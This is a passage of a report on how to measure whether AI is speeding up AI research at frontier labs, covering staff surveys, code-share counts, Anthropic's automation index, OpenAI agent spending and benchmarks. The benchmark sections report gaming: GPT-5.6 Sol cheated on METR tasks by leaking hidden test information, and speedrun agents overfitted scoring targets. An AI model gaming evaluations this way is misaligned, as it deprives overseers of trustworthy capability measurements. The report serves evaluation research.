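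In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic concluded that the model was still well below the company's human engineers at AI research and said that METR's external testing was consistent with this.

### Whether the trend can be right when the level is wrong

A biased survey could still show the trend in uplift if the bias stayed the same. Suppose a team's real uplift rises from 1.2 to 1.8 in a year, and everyone reports 1.5 times the real figure. Their answers rise from 1.8 to 2.7, so real and reported uplift both grow by 50%. But the team would give the same answers if real uplift stayed at 1.2 and people went from reporting 1.5 times the real figure to reporting 2.25 times.

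To METR's knowledge, its first trial is the only study that has compared self-reported and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. That provides only one estimate of the bias, from early 2025, so it can't show whether the bias has changed.

When a survey asks staff how much faster they work, the gap between the speedup they report and the increase in the value of their work can grow as models improve. Suppose a later model lets the researcher in the example build five dashboards in the time she now needs for one. Her week's work would have taken 560 hours by hand, so her truthful answer about speed rises from 4 to 14. If nobody needs the extra dashboards, her uplift in value is still 1.3.

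First impressions may also be too favourable. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic checked, each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind. Staff surveyed soon after a model arrives could therefore give higher estimates than they would three months later. People who join after agents have become routine may never have done the job without them, so they have little to compare with. Staff might also answer more cautiously if they knew that a high number could lead to restrictions on their work.

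Anthropic's published figures don't keep these conditions constant. In February 2026, the median estimate for Opus 4.6 was an uplift of 100%, or twice as much work, according to system card figures quoted in the newsletter issue *Special edition* (The Memo, 2026). The March poll's median for Mythos Preview was 4x, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The earlier survey covered only 16 people, while the later poll had 130 respondents and may have used different wording. A single answer can also shift the mean of such a small group considerably. Estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If all 16 people gave an estimate, leaving out the highest would lower the mean to about 115%.

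The surveys about replacing a researcher show how a change in procedure can create an apparent trend. By Anthropic's count, nobody thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, and five of 18 people later gave Mythos Preview at least a 50% chance of meeting it. But before the follow-up, five of 16 had given an answer above the lowest option for Opus 4.6, so the first answers show no rise, even though Mythos Preview was a stronger model.

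METR's respondents estimated their uplift in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. They gave all three figures in one sitting. People who believe AI is improving quickly may remember a smaller gain in the past and predict a larger one in the future, regardless of how their own work changed.

METR wants to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they report later. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be better at judging value across a company. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month to get more reliable answers about what people would sacrifice to keep it.

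If the same people answered the same question about value at the same point after each new model arrived, a large jump in their answers would be worth taking seriously, though a small one could easily come from a change in the respondents' bias. Neither Anthropic's surveys nor METR's yet form such a series.

### Uplift in forecasts

The size of the speedup matters to forecasters, as well as its trend. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, uses a model to relate faster research work to faster AI progress. Redwood Research's post contains a simplified version with somewhat different constants. In that version, AI progress speeds up less than staff do, because it also depends on computing power.

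The post's author estimates that AI progress would double at a serial labour acceleration of about 5x, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Anthropic estimates that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift in its poll. An uplift figure for coding alone would be too high for such a calculation, because coding is only part of research and AI speeds it up more than most of the rest. The post's author accordingly guesses 1.75x for research engineering and 1.55x overall.

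Forecasters can also use uplift to judge how far current models are from full automation. The Redwood Research author expected AI to be able to take over all of an AI company's coding in about four years. If staff really had a serial labour acceleration of 4x, that estimate would fall to about 1.3 years. Almost all of the drop would come from concluding that current models are more capable than the author had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

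An error in the survey would therefore greatly change the forecast. If the true figure is 4x, Anthropic is close to the 5x at which the author expects the rate of AI progress to double, and a doubling is also Anthropic's acceleration threshold. The company is still far from that point if the figure is 1.55x. Determining which case is true from Anthropic's poll would require a better estimate of how much its staff overstate their gains.

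## Counts of code, agent use and AI-led work inside companies

Companies also hold records of how their staff use AI. Code repositories store every change, accounts show how much each team spends on agents, and chat logs record how people worked. A company can use these records to track how AI's role changes from month to month. This doesn't require anyone to work without AI, as a trial would, or to guess how long a task would have taken without it, as a survey would.

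But the records measure activity, which can grow a great deal without progress speeding up. The companies also choose what to count and do most of the counting themselves.

### The share of code that AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code.

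The figure covers lines merged into production, the code that runs the company's products and systems. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because some lines not credited to Claude were written by other software, not people. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Researchers often write such code to run a single experiment, so the lower figure may leave out some of the code closest to research.

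Google has put its own share at 75%. This is comparable with Anthropic's figure only if both companies count the same kinds of code and attribute it the same way. If an engineer accepts 100 lines from an AI tool and then rewrites 30 of them, one company might credit AI with 100 lines and another with 70.

The share of code written by AI also stops being informative as it approaches 100%. If AI writes 98% of a company's code and a new model then becomes able to design experiments, research might speed up considerably, but the share could rise by at most two points, and errors in attribution could hide that rise. Anthropic's figure moved through most of the range from 0 to 100% in about 15 months.

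### Code merged per engineer

The amount of code has no such upper limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. This number stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It started to rise in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

Anthropic's report also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which matters because output was already rising in 2025. If engineers merged twice as much code that year as in each of the previous four, eight times the 2024 level would be only about 6.7 times the five-year average.

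Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. More code also did not mean faster work in METR's first trial. Anthropic still regards the rise as a sign of acceleration.

The company's two figures together do not show how much code people still write by hand. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 lines still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Either engineers have not cut back on their own coding, or many of those 160 lines came from other software or from Claude without attribution. Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% for the remainder to fall below the 2024 level.

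Counts also rise when AI makes low-priority work quick enough to be worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so they did not save the company four years of work.

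Coding activity has also grown outside the companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Claude Code accounted for 2.6 million a week, or 4.5% of public commits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Studies that compare coding activity with finished products find much smaller gains in the products, so a fourteenfold rise in commits should not be read as a fourteenfold rise in useful software.

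A count of merged code can also understate how much AI models are improving. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, so merged code could level off while the models keep improving. It could then jump if the company let its automated reviewer, which already reads every proposed change, approve changes without a person. In both cases the count would depend more on the company's review policy than on its models' abilities.

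### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index covers more than code. It estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does, using a six-level scale, AL0 to AL5, developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

The table combines Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which describes the levels, with the shares that Anthropic reported for August 2026.

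| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI identifies a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
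| AL0 to AL2 | AI gives less help, or none | Less than 10% |

Claude can therefore "lead" a task without choosing it. A researcher might ask why a model has become worse at arithmetic, let Claude run the tests, and then check Claude's explanation. That would fit the AL4 description, even though the researcher decided which question was worth asking and whether to believe the answer.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models assigned the levels of AI contribution.

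The percentage of research that AI leads depends on how each category of work is weighted. Suppose a company sorts its research into ten categories and AI leads four of them. If every category counts equally, AI leads 40% of the work. If those four take up only 15% of staff time, weighting by hours gives 15%. Weighting by hours also reduces a category's weight once AI leads it, because the work then takes less staff time. Weighting each category by how much it improves the next model would better measure acceleration, but that is much harder to estimate.

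A list of tasks from July 2026 also reflects a company that already used agents heavily. It includes work that people took on only because agents had made it easy, and it may leave out work that people had dropped by July. If Anthropic used the same list to judge earlier months, the index measures how AI's role in July's tasks changed over time, which is slightly different from measuring how much of February's work AI did.

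#### The rise from under 1% to 26%

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. A jump this large can come from a small change in how people work, because a task counts as AI-led at AL4 but not at AL3. Suppose a quarter of a company's tasks each need 40 minutes of close direction in February. By August, each needs one prompt and 30 minutes of checking. The AI-led share rises from zero to 25%, but staff save only ten minutes on each of those tasks.

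The AI-led share can also stay the same when a company saves far more time than in the previous case. If better models cut the human time on a task from six hours to one, but people still direct the work closely, the task stays at AL3.

Like a share of code, the share of tasks at each level cannot rise past 100%. More than 90% of Anthropic's research was already at AL3 or above in August, so that share can't rise much further. The AL4 share can still rise, while the AL5 share is zero and may stay there until an acceleration is well under way.

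Some readers have extended the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend on the shape of the curve. If the February figure was 1%, a straight line through it and the August figure reaches 51% in February 2027. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points reaches 92%, but neither curve gives the rate of AI progress.

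#### Claude as the rater

Having Claude rate the work makes it practical to assess thousands of tasks, but it introduces errors that could change over time. Agents leave detailed logs, while a researcher may settle the main question in a conversation that nobody writes down. A rater working from records could therefore give agents too much credit, and this error would grow as agents produced more of the records. A newer Claude model might also rate more generously than the one before it.

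Anthropic could test for both problems by having the people who did the work rate a random sample of tasks, and by running an old rating model on new records alongside its replacement. If the two models rated the same tasks differently, part of any rise in the index would come from the change of model.

Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index from inside the company. It also expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down, so a fall in the index would not necessarily mean Claude had become less able to do the work.

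Some of the work in the index may do little to make models more capable. During one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research. Most of the compute for AI-driven research therefore went to other work, but the split could change. If the AI-led share grew mainly through safety research, that growth would be weak evidence of a coming acceleration.

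### Agent spending and human help at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, reports that by the company's own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities.

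One chart in the post shows daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, spending was near zero in February 2026 and reached about $150 in June. It stayed close to that into July, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day would come to $150,000 a year per researcher.

A median is useful here because a few enthusiasts cannot raise it alone. But spending depends on price as well as use. Willison guesses that the steep climb began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost twice as much for the same work, a fourfold rise in spending would mean researchers had given agents only twice as much to do. Some of the money would also have gone on trying out the new model, whether or not the results were good.

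Spending is an early signal because it can rise within days of a new model's arrival, long before findings made with that model could improve a later one. An observer would quickly learn that researchers had changed how they work, but not whether the change was helping.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Inference is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. How much this growth affected other research depends on the starting share, which cannot have been more than 1%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly have affected other work, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would have left much less compute for experiments.

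In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, compute for experiments and inference for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Counting advances would measure progress more directly than counting tasks or lines of code, but someone would have to decide what qualifies as an advance and how to divide the credit.

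#### How often people have to step in

OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the cases where its agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours. The phrase "under human direction" is therefore an important part of OpenAI's definition of a research intern.

Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge its staff's Claude Code sessions, counting a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many of OpenAI's successes might count as failures under this rule.

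Both companies' figures also depend on which tasks staff give the agents. If staff give a better model harder work, the success rate can stay level while the model improves. If they learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them, the rate rises with no change in the model. Anthropic sorts tasks by difficulty, which reduces this problem, but warns that changes in workload can still cause short-term swings.

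The amount of help agents need may matter more for research speed than how often they need it. If an eight-hour task takes an hour of a researcher's attention, one person can keep eight agents busy. If it takes ten minutes, one person can keep 48 busy. Minutes of human attention per finished task would be a better early signal than the share of tasks that need help, because the minutes could fall sharply while that share stayed at 100%.

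The number of agents running at once is a poor guide to useful work because it does not measure how many of them produce a result that anyone uses. Anthropic had about 30,000 running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint.

### Reasons to push a count up or down

A count becomes less reliable when people benefit from changing it. If a company paid engineers by how much AI-written code they merged, the engineers could have agents rewrite code that already worked. Anthropic does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one incentive to inflate the count.

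Companies may want to report a high level of automation to impress investors and customers, or a low one to avoid stricter safeguards. On the scale in Anthropic's index, work reaches AL5 only if no person is involved. A company could therefore keep its work at AL4 by having someone approve each result with a click, even if that person never rejected anything.

A company might get the same misleading number without any dishonesty if it requires approvals for good safety reasons. An evaluator could check whether the number is misleading by looking at how long people spend on each approval and how often they change the outcome.

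### Whether progress has sped up along with automation

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that both companies' charts showed the level of automation rising while the rate of progress stayed the same. If these counts were good measures of acceleration, AI progress should have become faster as they rose.

Automation can increase without a matching increase in the rate of AI progress. But a steady rate in September would be weak evidence about the effect of automation in August, because findings made with agents' help can take months to reach a new model.

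Two months later, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that reached a different conclusion about the rate than Naam had. METR staff had worked at the company from August to October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Their main published evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

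Observers may disagree partly because they can see different models. With public models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate. That argument is much harder to sustain with Anthropic's newest internal models included, which an outsider could not have done in September 2026.

METR's result does not settle the matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices of analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. A figure of 1.1 would be close to Naam's reading. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the score covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look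 larger than it was.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its data included lines of code, pull requests and spending on agents over time, so it could compare these measures with the pace of progress. Readers mostly can't make that comparison because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

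Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what causes the speed-up could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promises an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from reading the report and the policy that the company appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

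METR believes that progress began to speed up in late 2025, but in February 2026 Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which counts as AL3 or below. Someone watching the automation index for a rise in the AI-led share would have had almost no warning during those first months.

Code merged per engineer started to rise earlier, in 2025, so it may be a leading indicator. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so the rise in code may have had little to do with that acceleration.

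## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

Counts of AI-led work rise only after staff start handing that work to a model. A developer can test a model on research tasks as soon as it exists, and can give its successor the same tasks a few months later.

Most of these tests give the agent a fixed problem, such as making a training program run faster without making the trained model worse, and limit the time, computing power or money it can use. A program scores the result. They also include a human baseline, which records what skilled people achieve on the same problem in a given number of hours. The baseline makes it possible to compare models with researchers as well as with each other.

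Automatic scoring makes a test easy to repeat, but it limits the test to work that a program can check, such as making a piece of code run faster. A program can't easily determine whether a research question was worth asking.

### The early benchmarks

Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 follow this pattern more or less closely.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce the results of published studies from their code and data | The published results |
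| MLE-bench | Compete in 75 contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions | The contests' human leaderboards |
| RE-Bench | Solve seven research-engineering problems in machine learning | Human experts working under time limits |
| PaperBench | Replicate AI research papers | Human researchers |

CORE-Bench no longer separates the leading models. According to Anthropic, AI systems reproduced results about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning the best models scored so close to the maximum that a better model couldn't score much higher.

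Up-to-date scores for the other three are hard to find. On RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents originally did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, and METR (2026) wrote in July that this still seemed to describe agents well. Companies have also set pass marks on tests of this kind. The system cards for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compare the models with the score an average person reaches in a set time. A pass mark discards information, because a model that barely passes gets the same result as one that is far better.

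### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times a run and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

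Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since they all start from the same code. The comparison with people also uses the same starting code, but the human baseline stops at eight hours. A researcher with a week would probably exceed a 4-times speed-up, so the result shows that Mythos Preview beats a day of skilled work, but not how many days a researcher would need to match it.

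Agents have also done well on a broader problem with a numerical score. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute. If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents used ten times as many hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

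### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can decide what to do next in an investigation. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the AI's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

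Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Neither result shows that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked all 129 moments as ones where the researcher's choice could have been better. Some of those choices may have been sensible but happened not to work. The judge could also see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's proposal, so any problems with it had not been discovered.

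Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. A model's success rate across all research decisions therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong decisions would win about 24% overall. It would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of decisions were detours.

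The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the moments were selected the same way for both models. With 129 moments, chance could shift each figure by 8 or 9 percentage points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. Part of the rise could come from the judge preferring the newer model's style. Anthropic calls the result an early signal that AI is getting better at the judgement calls that research depends on. The signal would be stronger if the moments were a random sample of research decisions and if people had also rated some of them.

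### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon compares different tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR measures how consistently a model completes each task and works out the task length at which it would succeed half the time, which is called the model's 50% time horizon.

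A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model may need far less time, and it may do much worse on other kinds of 12-hour tasks.

Although the horizon has no maximum, METR can measure it well only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model sometimes fails. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. By then the suite had few tasks that were hard enough for the best models, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

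Long tasks had been scarce even before that. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, so one extra success raises the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points. The task topics were also public, so a developer could improve its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

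#### Three values for one model

Cheating caused a different problem in METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

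| How METR treats attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the horizon, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

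METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is reasonable evidence about one model's risks but of little use for detecting acceleration, because anyone who fills a gap in the measurements by assuming that the trend continued will miss any departure from it.

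#### The longer suite

In November 2026, METR updated its tests to include more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information summarised by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for task length. At that rate, making a suite's tasks eight times as long would extend its useful life by less than a year.

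Models did worse when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ramez Naam, the technology writer who doubted that automation had sped up progress, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them right or wrong. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which agents manage much shorter tasks on real work than METR's chart would suggest. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These internal figures depend on which tasks staff choose to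 give the agents, but they are evidence that the horizon on test tasks is a poor estimate of how long an agent can work unaided inside a company.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent improves a system as much as a person would for the same money. The agent gives better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it.

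The definition assumes that agents make their gains early and then slow down more than people do. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, running it again achieves little.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an earlier note, METR (2026) argued that such a contest is informative because it resembles real work on training language models and has a long record of human effort. By April 2026, AI agents had been credited with four recent contributions.

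To estimate what human improvements cost, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They reported spending about 140 hours on six contributions that together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1% reduction. METR also had a Claude model estimate the hours behind every contribution from the code and discussions. These estimates were lower than the contributors' own and only weakly related to them, so METR scaled them up. Its final estimate was roughly 16 hours for each 1% reduction, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

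METR then ran six models on a version of the code from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. Training times vary a little from run to run, and an agent can mistake a lucky run for progress, so METR timed the solutions again. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and had made training about 1.5% faster by the end. At $3,300, it had gained about as much as a person would for the same money, which is 1.3% at METR's rate.

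This is far below Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's task. The two tests used different models and different starting code. NanoGPT contributors had already made most of the easy efficiency improvements, as engineers at an AI company have presumably done with their own training code.

The dollar values are uncertain because they depend on METR's estimate of human costs. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 to gain 1%, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The order of the models stays roughly the same, so a large rise from one model to the next would be more informative than the value for any single model.

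The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked some of the changes, including a faster way to load data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own training logs. But he described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. He rejected some as too closely fitted to the contest's target, and METR considers these a form of cheating. Agents had cheated more openly in earlier versions of the task, so METR had moved the timer and scoring code out of their reach.

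Memory can also inflate the results. METR initially started some runs from a record set in 2024, but excluded them because Claude Opus 4.7 applied improvements that contributors had published since then. Starting from a recent record avoids this problem, but the code then already includes improvements made by agents, which leaves less for the next agent to find. Tracking the horizon for years would therefore require a supply of new problems.

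If agents keep up with people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the horizon will no longer exist. METR notes that if this held across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions. An observer could watch the horizon grow before that point, whereas scores on a saturated benchmark can no longer rise. For now, the gains are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the speedrun. The measure also covers only agents working alone, so it would not capture an acceleration from people and agents working together.

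### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on problems that have no numerical score to improve. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's answer as if for a leading conference.

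An alternative would be to submit AI-written papers for ordinary peer review, but the outcome would depend heavily on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer could also submit many papers and publicise only the ones that were accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One paper's question was whether people can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The other's was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 budget for running Claude itself, and separate computing power for experiments.

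The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors.

The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality traits had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect the loss of accuracy and then claimed that no method of that type could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

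The agents could have known that their papers were weak, because their own review process never accepted a draft and it raised many of the problems human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw many of the same failures. This agent did find a real-world dataset, but it spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, most of it before it began testing its best idea at scale. METR's estimates of the same model's time horizon ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, and one could not have predicted from even the highest estimate whether the model could answer this question.

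Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research, and companies have since released stronger models.

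A larger uncertainty is how much AI research resembles these two questions. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are good at improving a metric could speed up research a lot even if they can't write a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions.

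### Why saturation cannot date an acceleration

Test results can come months before real use, because a developer can get them before most staff have tried the model. The length of this lead is unknown and could differ from task to task.

Once a test is saturated, its score provides no further information about when AI research speeds up. After agents could reproduce almost every study in CORE-Bench, the score would have stayed near its maximum whether AI research doubled in speed or didn't change. Saturation shows that agents have acquired one ability that research requires, but how soon an acceleration follows depends on the abilities that the test leaves out.

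Benchmark scores can also mislead before they saturate. If a model's ability rose by the same amount with each release, its scores on a typical benchmark might be 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. An observer might see gains of 22, 46 and 22 points and wrongly conclude that progress had sped up and then slowed down.

A harder test can avoid saturation but still detect acceleration too late. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to late 2025, but agents were still failing the shadow evaluations in mid-2026.

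Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work. This narrow progress could still feed back into AI research if it included the skills needed to find better algorithms. If it covered only some kinds of improvement, such as tuning settings, the remaining kinds would limit overall progress.

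The most useful tests for early warning are therefore those that resemble work researchers still do themselves and that current models can partly do, with plenty of room for improvement. The next-step test would come close to meeting these criteria if Anthropic sampled its moments at random, and so would the expenditure horizon if METR measured it on several fresh problems. If a new model scored much higher on both than earlier models had, that would be a reason to check how the company's research was changing before it finished its next model.

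## Why faster tasks need not mean faster research

A model that does well on research tasks can speed up only the parts of a project that consist of such tasks. The other parts, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, take as long as before and make up a growing share of the total time.

### Amdahl's law

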